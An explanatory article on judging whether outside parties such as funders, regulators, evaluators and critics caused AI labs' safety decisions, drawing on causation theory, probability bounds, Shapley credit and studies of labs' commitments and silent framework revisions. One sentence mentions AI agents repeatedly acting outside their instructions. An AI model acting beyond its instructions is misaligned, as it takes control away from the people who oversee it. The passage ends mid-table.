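# Evaluating whether outside influence changed an AI lab's safety decisions

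## Why is it hard to know whether outsiders changed an AI lab's decisions?

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and many more people outside them try to make those companies more careful. Philanthropists fund research and campaigns, governments pass laws, specialist testers examine models, and critics publish scorecards. Many of these people say their efforts worked. Evaluating outside influence means checking such claims by finding out whether a company made a safety decision because of someone who does not run it, or would have made the same decision anyway.

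### Labs, safety decisions and safety frameworks

In this field, "lab" usually means a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outside party is anyone who tries to influence a lab without running it, such as a funder, a regulator, an independent evaluator, a campaigner or a rival lab. Non-executive board members also count, because they oversee the managers but do not manage the lab themselves.

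A safety decision is a choice by a lab that affects the risk from its models. It may concern a release date, a test, a safeguard, or who can overrule management. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic switched on a stricter set of protections, which it calls ASL-3, for some of its models. The protections include classifiers, programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon.

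That decision followed from a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and dates from September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes its core as a set of if-then commitments, under which a model that passes a certain level of biological skill, for example, must have stricter safeguards. Twelve companies had published similar policies by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. All twelve policies cover safeguards on released models, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight.

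Labs also rewrite their frameworks, and a rewrite is itself a safety decision. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

### The routes of influence

Money is one way outsiders can influence a lab. A funder can attach conditions, for instance that an outside review must come before a release, and can enforce them under a contract by withholding the next payment or, if the terms allow, going to court. Without a written condition, the funder's only leverage is the lab's hope of more money. Investors can also push towards less caution. The newsletter Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays the argument that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs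 will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce returns. Philanthropic funders often pay an evaluator or a campaign group instead of the lab, which adds a step between the grant and any decision the lab makes.

A board seat carries more direct power. In an ordinary company, the directors together appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and they can ask for internal papers. But a single director has one vote and a duty of confidentiality.

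Legislators and regulators can compel AI labs to act. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. A regulator can seek penalties for breaches of such a law, and an investigator can often demand documents that campaigners would never see. Governments also use persuasion. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord, in which the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the accord is voluntary and that Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating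 ambition*, summarised part of it as an instruction to "police yourselves".

Outside evaluators get into a lab because the lab lets them in, on terms the two sides negotiate. In November 2026, Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, with scoped access and a right to explain publicly the limits of their work. Anthropic's terms with METR give Anthropic no veto over what METR publishes. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. An evaluator may therefore have a contractual right to examine a lab's work and speak about it, but it has no right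 to stop a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That seems correct as a description of formal power, though a lab that removed its evaluators would face pressure to explain why.

Public critics have no formal power over an AI lab. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses the labs' safety practices in a public index, but no lab has to respond. Critics work through people who have leverage over the lab, such as its customers, its staff and the legislators who may regulate it.

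We can infer little from an outside party's formal power beyond what it could have forced a lab to do. For example, a regulator may have the power to fine a lab that would have complied anyway, and a critic with no formal power may persuade the engineer who writes the safeguard.

### Attribution, contribution and safety

People who claim influence may be claiming either attribution or contribution. Attribution is the claim that a change happened because of a particular outside party. Contribution is the weaker claim that the outside party was one of several causes that together produced the change.

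The spread of safety frameworks illustrates the difficulty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such framework and counts eleven companies that adopted similar ones afterwards. Anthropic writes that its policy "did encourage" other companies, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. METR, however, states that it introduced the concept in 2023. Governments were also involved, since sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks. Anthropic, METR and the governments plausibly all contributed. It is much harder to know what OpenAI would have done had Anthropic published nothing, which one would need to know to attribute OpenAI's framework to Anthropic. Defining what it means to say that OpenAI acted "because of" Anthropic is a separate problem.

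Neither claim shows whether anyone is safer. An outside party might cause a lab to publish a framework that the lab then ignores. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than a hundred experts, found that evidence on whether risk management practices work in the real world "remains limited". It also cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth". Influence can also do harm. GovAI worries that other companies will treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, in which case Anthropic would have influenced its rivals a second time, with the opposite effect on safety.

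An evaluator needs separate evidence that the lab's practice changed, that an outside party contributed to the change, and that the change reduced risk. People who claim success tend to offer evidence for one of these and assume the other two.

### Four difficulties

Labs make decisions, such as when to release a model, in private meetings and messages, and then choose how much of their reasoning to publish. Even when a lab invites reviewers in, it can keep their evidence from the public. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. After the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the report, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted version and accepted that this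 "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR was studying the speed of research, which leaves data behind, but motives are harder to document. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees, including their accounts of why managers did something, unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

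An outsider's influence is hard to isolate because many pressures act on a lab at once. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR and two other organisations would assess its models from inside the company. In September Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord. Meanwhile, Сизов recounts, cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had been coming to light every week or two since late August, and had strengthened calls for independent checks. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The incidents may be a confounder, a factor that affects both the outside party's action and the lab's decision. They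 could have led outsiders to demand inspection and OpenAI to accept it, even if the demand made no difference. The decision may also have been overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes were each enough to produce it. If the pledge and the accord would each have brought the assessors in alone, removing either one would change nothing, so neither would appear to have had an effect.

There are few labs to compare. Researchers studying the effect of factory inspections can compare thousands of factories, some inspected and some not. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as signatories, which leaves hardly any large American developer as a comparison. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered for the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but companies that volunteer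 for review may be the ones already inclined to act on it. The labs also watch and copy one another, so pressure on one can change what the others do.

Labs and outsiders both have reasons to credit outside influence or deny it. A campaign group has to show its donors results. An evaluator that hopes for further access to a lab may prefer to keep quiet about an argument it won. A lab may want to present a safeguard as its own idea, since admitting that a lawsuit produced it would invite more lawsuits, or it may find it useful to thank a government. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions both the company's own earlier commitment and the accord, but does not say how much either mattered. These motives don't make the statements false, but anyone assessing outside influence should give more weight to admissions that go against the speaker's interests. For example, Anthropic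 concedes that its capability thresholds mostly failed to create the agreement about risk it had hoped for, and this admission is more informative than its account of the policy's successes.

### Who needs the answer, and how sure they must be

A funder can decide to renew a grant without proof that the last one succeeded, because a modest chance of success may be enough. Suppose a real improvement in a lab's safeguards would be worth five times as much as the next best use of the same money. Renewal is then the better choice if the funder thinks the new grant has more than a one in five chance of producing such an improvement. The funder does need an unbiased estimate of that chance, and the grantee, who knows most about what happened, is badly placed to supply one. A mistake costs one grant, and the funder can correct it at the next renewal.

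A board member deciding whether to stay has more at stake personally than a funder does, and the choice is harder to undo. A director who stays without influence lends their reputation to decisions they would not defend. But leaving means giving up a vote and access to board papers, probably for good, and the successor may care less about safety. The director therefore has to judge what the board would have done with someone else in the seat, and needs to be more confident in that judgment than a funder would. The evidence can stay confidential, because it only has to convince the director. The danger is self-deception, since few people like to conclude that their years on a board had no effect.

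A regulator defending a rule needs the strongest case of the three. The rule binds every company it covers, including those that were already careful, and the regulator has to justify the cost to legislators and perhaps to judges. The evidence has to be public and withstand challenges from the companies' lawyers and experts. That standard is hard to meet early on. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it too soon to assess in detail how laws such as California's would affect labs' practices or the resulting risks. They also warned that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A legislature may therefore reasonably pass a rule based on a plausible argument and still expect the regulator to provide evidence some years later of what the rule changed.

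## What does it mean to say that an outsider caused a decision?

The simplest test is whether the lab would have made the same decision if the outside party had not acted. Evaluators call what the lab would have done without that action the counterfactual. If a lab postponed a release after a regulator wrote to it, and would have released the model on time without the letter, then the letter caused the delay. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, it is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory of causation on the same idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) surveys the debate since then, which has cast doubt on every simple version of the theory.

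Anyone who applies the test has to decide how much of history to change. Lewis's answer was to keep everything the same until just before the event in question, remove the event, and consider what would have followed. Suppose that criminals used a model to attack a hospital's computers, and that the attack prompted both the regulator's letter and a push for delay by the lab's own engineers. Because the attack came before the letter, the evaluator has to ask what the lab would have done after the attack if the regulator had not written, rather than assume that without the letter there would have been no attack and therefore no delay. The engineers might have won the delay on their own.

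Often nobody can be sure the lab would have decided differently without the outsider. Lewis later allowed for chance by counting one event as a cause of another if the second would have been much less likely without the first. By this definition, a funder who raised the chance of a lab adopting a safeguard from 10% to 70% caused the adoption if it happened, even though the lab might have adopted the safeguard anyway.

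### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Suppose regulators in California and Brussels order a lab, on the same day, to evaluate whether its next model can help with biological weapons, and the lab would have obeyed either order alone. The evaluation is then overdetermined, as OpenAI's decision to admit outside assessors may have been. By the simple test, neither regulator had any influence, even though the lab would not have done the evaluation without at least one of the orders.

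*Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) discusses a barn full of straw that catches fire when lightning strikes it just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette end into the same spot. People hesitate to say that the lightning caused the fire, or that the cigarette did. Mackie concludes that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle such cases and that we are free to adopt a rule for them. Courts have adopted the rule that if two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the harm, both are liable, since otherwise each could escape liability by blaming the other. An evaluator doesn't have to assign liability and can report that either order was enough and that the lab would not have run the tests without at least one of them.

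In pre-emption, one cause acts first and stops another from acting. In a standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. Similarly, suppose California issues its order in March, and Brussels, which had planned the same order for April, drops it. Without California, the lab would still have run the tests a month later, so by the simple test, California again had no influence. Yet California, not Brussels, plainly caused the tests. Lewis's solution was to follow the chain of events. California's order led the lab's compliance staff to draw up a test plan, and the plan led the lab to hire testers. By the time the plan existed, Brussels had dropped its order, so without the plan there would have been no tests. No such chain runs from Brussels to the tests.

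That solution fails if Brussels issues its order in April anyway, after the lab has started work, because the lab would then have run the tests even if California's order had never reached it. In 2000 Lewis proposed looking instead at whether preventing one event, or changing its timing or details, would change whether, when or how another happens. On this approach, California was the cause if the lab would have run slightly different tests had California asked for them, and if changing Brussels's order would have altered nothing. Evaluators can apply this by comparing the details of what each outsider demanded with the details of what the lab did. However, the approach counts too many things as causes. A heavy dinner can slow down a poison and so affect the time and manner of a death, but few people would say that the dinner killed the victim.

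In the pre-emption example, California's claim to have caused the tests is true, but its order brought them forward by only a month. Someone deciding whether the California office is worth its budget should give more weight to how much earlier the tests happened than to whether California caused them.

### A necessary part of a sufficient package

Most outside influence works only in combination with other things. Mackie's example is a house fire that investigators trace to a short circuit. The short circuit was not enough by itself, since the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. Together these three conditions were sufficient, but the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The set was not necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie called this kind of cause an INUS condition, meaning an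 insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

Suppose an outside evaluator reports that a model gives novices dangerous help with chemistry, and the lab responds by adding a classifier. The lab acts because its head of security takes the report to the chief executive, its engineers already have a prototype, and no rival is about to release a competing model. Without those three conditions, the report would not have led to the classifier, and a new law could have led to one without any report. In Mackie's notation, the result occurs if and only if (AX or Y) holds, where A is the report, X is the three conditions, and Y covers every other set of conditions that would be enough to produce a classifier. Saying that the report caused the classifier means claiming that A and X were both present, that X would not have been enough without A, and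 that no set of conditions in Y was complete.

An evaluator can make this claim without listing everything in X and Y, just as a fire investigator need not list everything a fire requires. But the evaluator does have to look for other routes to the decision. If a law had already obliged the lab to add a classifier, the report was redundant. Mackie's definition therefore does not solve overdetermination, as he accepted, but it does handle pre-emption. An order that Brussels planned but never issued is not a complete route, so California's order can still count as the cause.

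Mackie also held that every cause is relative to some comparison, which he called the causal field. A dose of radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer this year and not earlier, but not why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not. Likewise, the evaluator's report may explain why the lab added its classifier in June and not in January, but not why this lab added one when three others that received the same report did nothing. The head of security may explain that difference. A claim of influence is therefore incomplete unless it states the comparison.

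By "contribution", evaluators often mean an INUS condition, which is a necessary part of a package of factors that together were enough to produce the result, though other packages could have produced it too. Palenberg (2023), in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*, describes how John Mayne built this idea into contribution analysis, a method that tests each link in the chain from an action to its supposed result. But the condition is easy to meet. The lab's electricity supply was also a necessary part of the package, and establishing that would not be worth an evaluation.

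### Hastening, strengthening and preserving a decision

Outsiders often change when a lab acts, how far it goes or how long it keeps to its decision. Much of the disagreement about whether an outsider caused a decision comes from treating the decision as a single event that either happens or does not.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February. According to Bennett, common sense counts the rain as a cause of the delay but not of the fire. Similarly, campaigners who win three more months of testing before a release cause the delay but not the release. Outsiders can also bring a safeguard forward. If a lab adopted a safeguard in March because of an outsider and would otherwise have adopted it in September, the outsider gained six months of protection. The value of those six months depends on which models the lab was running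 and who was trying to misuse them. An evaluator can find this effect by asking whether the lab would have had the safeguard in June, but will miss it by asking only whether the lab would have adopted the safeguard eventually.

An outsider may also strengthen a decision the lab was going to make anyway. A lab that had planned two weeks of testing might allow six after an evaluator objects. The evaluator caused the extra four weeks but couldn't fairly take credit for all six.

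An outsider's effect is hardest to see when it prevents a reversal. Suppose a lab adopts a safeguard in 2024 without outside pressure. In 2026 its managers plan to remove it to save computing costs, but they drop the plan after a non-executive director objects. The director played no part in the original decision, but without the objection the safeguard would be gone. Because nothing has visibly changed, the director needs evidence that the managers had such a plan and would have gone through with it. Even then, the managers may revive the plan the following year, in which case the director only postponed the reversal.

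### The probability that the influence was needed

Even after defining the decision carefully, an evaluator seldom knows what the lab would have decided without the outsider, and so has to work with probabilities. In 1999 the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity as the probability that an effect would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) derives what can be learned about this probability from data about groups.

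Let x mean that an outside party exerted its influence on a lab, and x′ that it did not. Let y mean that the lab made the change, and y′ that it did not. P(y|x) is then the proportion of influenced labs that made the change, and P(y|x′) is the proportion of uninfluenced labs that made it. The probability of necessity can be no lower than

max(0, [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / P(y|x))

and no higher than

min(1, P(y′|x′) / P(y|x)).

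Both formulas assume that the influence is unconfounded, meaning that the influenced labs would have behaved like the others if nobody had influenced them.

In an invented example, labs make the change in 60% of cases with the influence and 45% without it. If a lab was influenced and made the change, the probability that it would not have done so without the influence is at least (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.60, or 25%, and at most 0.55 / 0.60, or about 92%.

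The range is wide because very different mixtures of labs can produce the same percentages. Here are the two extremes for a group of 100.

| Type of lab | Number if influence never backfires | Number if influence backfires as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with or without the influence | 45 | 5 |
| Changes only with the influence | 15 | 55 |
| Changes only without the influence | 0 | 40 |
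| Never changes | 40 | 0 |

In both columns, 60 labs change with the influence and 45 change without it. In the first column, 15 of those 60 would not have changed without the influence, compared with 55 in the second. More data of the same kind would not help show which column is correct, because nobody can observe the same lab both with and without the influence at the same time.

If the evaluator can assume that influence never backfires, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity, the first column is correct and the probability of necessity is exactly 25%. That assumption is far from safe here. A lab might refuse a safeguard it had been about to adopt because it did not want to be seen giving in to a campaign. Without the assumption, the probability is still at least 25%. To claim a 92% chance that its influence was needed at one lab, a campaign group would have to accept that the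 same kind of influence would stop 40 labs in every 100 from making a change they would otherwise have made.

The lower bound depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the influence doubles the rate of change, say from 30% to 60%, the probability that a given lab needed the influence in order to change is at least 50%. Tian and Pearl point out that courts have often held a company responsible for an illness when exposure to its product more than doubled the risk. They note that this is a cautious way to apply the "more probable than not" standard if there is no confounding. In the invented example, the influence raises the rate by only a third, so we can't conclude from the group data alone that a lab's change was more likely than not due to the influence.

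Knowing more about the lab can greatly narrow the range. Suppose that half the labs in the example have a safety chief on the executive committee, and that these labs make the change in 90% of cases, with or without the influence. The other half make it in 30% of cases with the influence and never without it. The averages are still 60% and 45%. But if a lab of the second kind made the change, it needed the influence, while if a lab of the first kind did, the probability that it needed the influence is at most 11%. A funder who knows only the averages might reasonably say that there is at least a one in four chance that its influence was needed, which is much too high for a lab of the first kind.

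Evidence about the steps between the influence and the decision helps less than one might expect. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) gives the example of Ann, a girl who takes a medicine and is healthy. The medicine raises the proportion of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that Ann owes her health to it is between 50% and 100%. Even if researchers check any number of intermediate steps of the same kind, and every one turns out as it should if the medicine worked, the range may narrow only to between 58% and 100%. A single step of the right kind can be more informative. If Ann could have obtained the medicine only by prescription, and the medicine cures every child who would otherwise be sick, then learning that she took it fixes the probability that the prescription made her healthy at two thirds. Evidence that a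 step failed can be more decisive, because it can bring the probability down to zero. Process tracing, which weighs evidence about a single decision, therefore needs more than a series of steps that went as expected.

If the influence is confounded, the range itself may be wrong. For example, outside evaluators may work mainly with labs that already take safety seriously. If the influenced labs in the invented example would have made the change anyway in 55% of cases rather than 45%, the range for the probability of necessity falls to between 8% and 75%.

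Tian and Pearl show with made-up figures for a drug that confounding can also hide a cause. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which suggests a probability of necessity of 12.5%. When patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 takers die and 28 of 1,000 non-takers do. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 patients would die without the drug, and the 28 non-takers who died account for all of them. So both takers who died would have lived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 100%. An evaluator of outside influence will rarely have both kinds of data, because nobody is going to randomise which labs a regulator writes to.

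These formulas apply to yes-or-no outcomes, but an evaluator may want to know whether an outsider strengthened a decision. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects with ordinal outcomes* (2024) extends the approach to outcomes with several ordered levels, such as no testing, internal testing and independent testing. With suitable data, an evaluator can then put limits on the probability that a lab that chose independent testing under outside pressure would have chosen internal testing without it. For yes-or-no outcomes, the general limits reduce to those of Tian and Pearl.

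### Dividing the credit

When several outsiders contributed to a change, each may want to know its share. The simple method is to give each party the full difference between what happened and what would have happened without that party. If the change is worth 1, the two regulators whose orders were each sufficient both get 0, so nobody gets credit for a real improvement. If both orders had been needed, each regulator would get 1, and the credit would add up to twice the value of the improvement.

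Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a measure from cooperative game theory that avoids both results. A party's Shapley value is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. If either regulator alone was enough, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0. If both had to act, the first adds 0 and the second adds 1. Each regulator joins first in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2 in both situations. Sempere compares the first situation to the invention of calculus, which either Newton or Leibniz would have completed without the other. The shares always add up to the total, and interchangeable parties always get equal shares.

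Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something different, the degree of responsibility, which depends on how many other things would have to change before a party's action became decisive. Suppose a board of eleven directors votes 6–5 to postpone a release. Each of the six is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the vote were 11–0, five colleagues would have to switch sides before any one director's vote mattered, so each director's responsibility would be 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the same values and stresses that they do not behave like probabilities. They also need not add up to 1.

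| Situation | Simple counterfactual credit | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either regulator was enough | 0 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Neither was enough alone | 1 each | 1 each | 1/2 each |

Shapley values also depend on who counts as a party. The lab had to cooperate before any tests could take place. If we add it to the example in which either regulator was enough, the lab receives 2/3 of the credit and each regulator's share drops from 1/2 to 1/6, even though the facts are the same. Sempere shows similar shifts when a government counts as ten agencies instead of one. A campaign group that publishes its share of the credit for a safeguard should therefore also publish the list of parties.

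A more serious objection is that a funder cannot tell from a share of credit what the next grant will do. Suppose two funders support an evaluator. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2, whether either grant alone would cover the evaluator's costs or both are needed. But if one funder withdraws, the work will continue in the first case and stop in the second.

Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984) had already rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which credits each person with a fixed fraction of what a group achieves, in favour of counting the difference each act makes. An article in Philosophy Now illustrates the point with four people who can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty other people alone. Someone who compared shares would count only 25 lives for staying, so they would leave to save the fifty, and the hundred would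 die.

Defenders of Shapley values reply that funders often decide together, and that each then errs by taking credit for the full difference. Sempere gives an example, borrowed from Rohin Shah, in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units of benefit, or they can each fund a separate project worth 10. If each takes full credit for the joint project, both prefer 15 to 10, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each gets credit for only 7.5 units of the joint project, so both choose the separate projects. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* extends this argument to funders who share goals without formally coordinating, and calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations involving cooperation.

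That is too strong as advice about what to do next. If Bob has already paid for half of the joint project and cannot get the money back, Alice adds 15 units by paying the other half and only 10 by going elsewhere. A defender of the Shapley value can answer that Bob's payment is now fixed, so Alice is the only party with a choice, and that with one party the Shapley value equals the simple counterfactual difference. But applying the method this way requires Alice to work out first what Bob will do. Two funders who are still deciding whether to renew would do better to talk to each other than to calculate shares, because if each assumes that the other will pay, both may withdraw and the evaluator will close.

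A funder choosing its next grant must also consider labs that have not yet made the change. Tian and Pearl call the chance that influence would produce the change in such a lab the probability of sufficiency. If influence is unconfounded and never prevents a change that a lab would otherwise have made, this probability equals [P(y|x) − P(y|x′)] / [1 − P(y|x′)]. With the rates of 60% and 45%, that is 0.15 / 0.55, or 27%, which is close to the 25% probability of necessity. The two probabilities can also differ widely. Suppose that labs make some difficult change in 6% of cases with the influence and 1% without it. A funder whose grantee has succeeded at one lab can then be 83% confident that the influence was needed there, but the chance of success at the next lab is only about 5%. Even that figure assumes that labs will keep responding as they did before, which Tian and Pearl warn is less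 justified in economic systems, where outside pressures keep changing, than in medicine.

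## How can an outsider tell that a lab's safety practice changed at all?

An evaluator has to establish that a lab's safety practice changed, how, and when, before asking who changed it. This requires a dated description of the practice from before the outside party acted and another from afterwards. The dates matter because the outside party can only have influenced decisions made after it acted, and a lab may announce a decision months after making it.

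Suppose a campaigner spent April 2025 urging Anthropic to screen conversations for help with biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that do this. Anthropic had already described plans for such classifiers in October 2024. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to apply the protections to its next model some time after launching the previous one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The campaigner may have hastened or strengthened the work but cannot have started it.

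### Statements, commitments, safeguards and costly choices

Some outcomes reveal much more than others about how a lab behaves, and a statement reveals the least. When a chief executive tells a newspaper that safety comes first, the lab gives up nothing, and nobody can later show that it broke its word. A detailed statement is better because it at least records what the lab intended and when. Anthropic's October 2024 plans, for example, described future safeguards at length, but the company labelled the plans "non-binding".

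Outsiders can learn more from a written commitment, because it records what the lab said it will do and they can quote it back to the lab. Breaking it may embarrass the lab, and in California may also be illegal. But the lab usually wrote the commitment itself and can rewrite it, and its staff may never carry it out.

A working safeguard is one that the lab has applied to real models. In its May 2025 report, Anthropic mentions more than 100 new security controls, including some that limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models. It also says that 5.2% of its employees work in security-related jobs, just inside the 5–10% it had forecast in its policy. Outsiders can test some safeguards themselves. For example, anyone with an account can try to get past the classifiers, and Anthropic pays invited researchers to do so. Outsiders have to trust the company or its auditors about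 internal controls. A lab can also switch a safeguard off later. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to weaker protections if the model turned out not to need the stronger ones.

The strongest evidence of a change is a choice that sacrifices money or a lead over competitors, such as delaying a release or turning down a contract. A lab concerned only with its image would be reluctant to make such a choice. The evaluator still has to check that safety was the reason, because a lab that is short of computing power or still fixing faults in a product may prefer to describe a delay as caution. The safety explanation is much stronger if there is evidence that the model was ready to ship and that someone inside the lab argued for shipping it. Safeguards also involve sacrifices, so they are not sharply distinct from these choices. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, use extra computing power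 and sometimes block legitimate requests.

This ordering ranks changes by how strong they are as evidence, not by how much good they do. A cheap filter may prevent more harm than a three-month delay. Outsiders also tend to have the most influence over the changes that provide the weakest evidence, since it is easier to get a lab to sign something than to postpone a product. An evaluator should therefore report exactly what changed and not count a new commitment as a new safeguard.

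### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The commitments included testing their models for dangerous capabilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the sixteen companies kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording the companies had accepted. The indicators include whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats and whether it reports its models' limitations. A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed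 that it met the indicator. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had had the least time, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights. These are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copied them could run the model without the lab's safeguards. The average for weight security was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 23%, which treats the software company Palantir as having met all three of the indicators for weight security instead of none.)

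Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero both when its documents fell short and when they found no relevant documents, so a zero does not show that the company left its weights unprotected. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report to the public, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. Anthropic, for example, scored zero for restricting access to weights to the staff who need it. Five months after the cut-off date, it described a system under which employees need a second person's approval to get access. That description refers readers to a July 2023 post that discusses the same control, so the practice may be much older than the zero suggests. Someone who compared only the score and the later description might conclude instead that Anthropic had tightened its rules in early 2025, perhaps under outside pressure.

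A high score does not show that the commitments changed anything either. Wang and colleagues searched for actions since the start of 2023, months before anyone signed, and did not score the companies' earlier practices for comparison. Some points were also easy to earn. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. The highest-scoring commitment, at 92%, was to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, but half of the companies met it only because they had no models that produce either. Early signatories scored higher than late ones, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly so that the public can learn whether it changed what they did.

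The scores may prove more useful as a baseline. Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for every score, so another researcher could apply the same indicators to documents from the end of 2026 and compare the scores. But a move from zero to one would show only that the company had published something new, unless the researcher could also find out when the practice began.

### Changes that labs do not announce

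An outsider can start with the lab's own list of revisions to its safety framework, though that list is often incomplete. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve companies' frameworks, nine related documents, and everything the companies had published to explain their revisions. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the companies.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then classified each material change by what someone who had read only the company's explanation would know. A change was announced if that reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the explanation mentioned the commitment, or the group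 of commitments it belonged to, but not what had happened to it. It was silent if the explanation did not mention the commitment even in general terms.

Let M be the number of material changes in a revision, P the number that the company partly announced, and S the number that were silent. The silent revision rate then has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

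xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so the rate covers only the other eight. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

Meta announced in its change log that, for high-risk models, it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". Google DeepMind partly announced a change when it reported that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. One definition had referred to AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate, and the new version kept the acceleration but dropped the number and the dates. OpenAI made an unannounced change that matters to outside evaluators. It had promised to continue enabling external research and government access when it released models, but the next version contained only a discretionary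 clause about outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's change log mentioned this change.

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 changes to existing commitments, and 75% of them weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If we include these additions, the weakened, removed and moved commitments make up a little under half of all material changes.

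Companies were also less open about weakenings. The table covers the eight revisions that came with an explanation.

| Type of change | Number | Silent on the strict standard | Silent on the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
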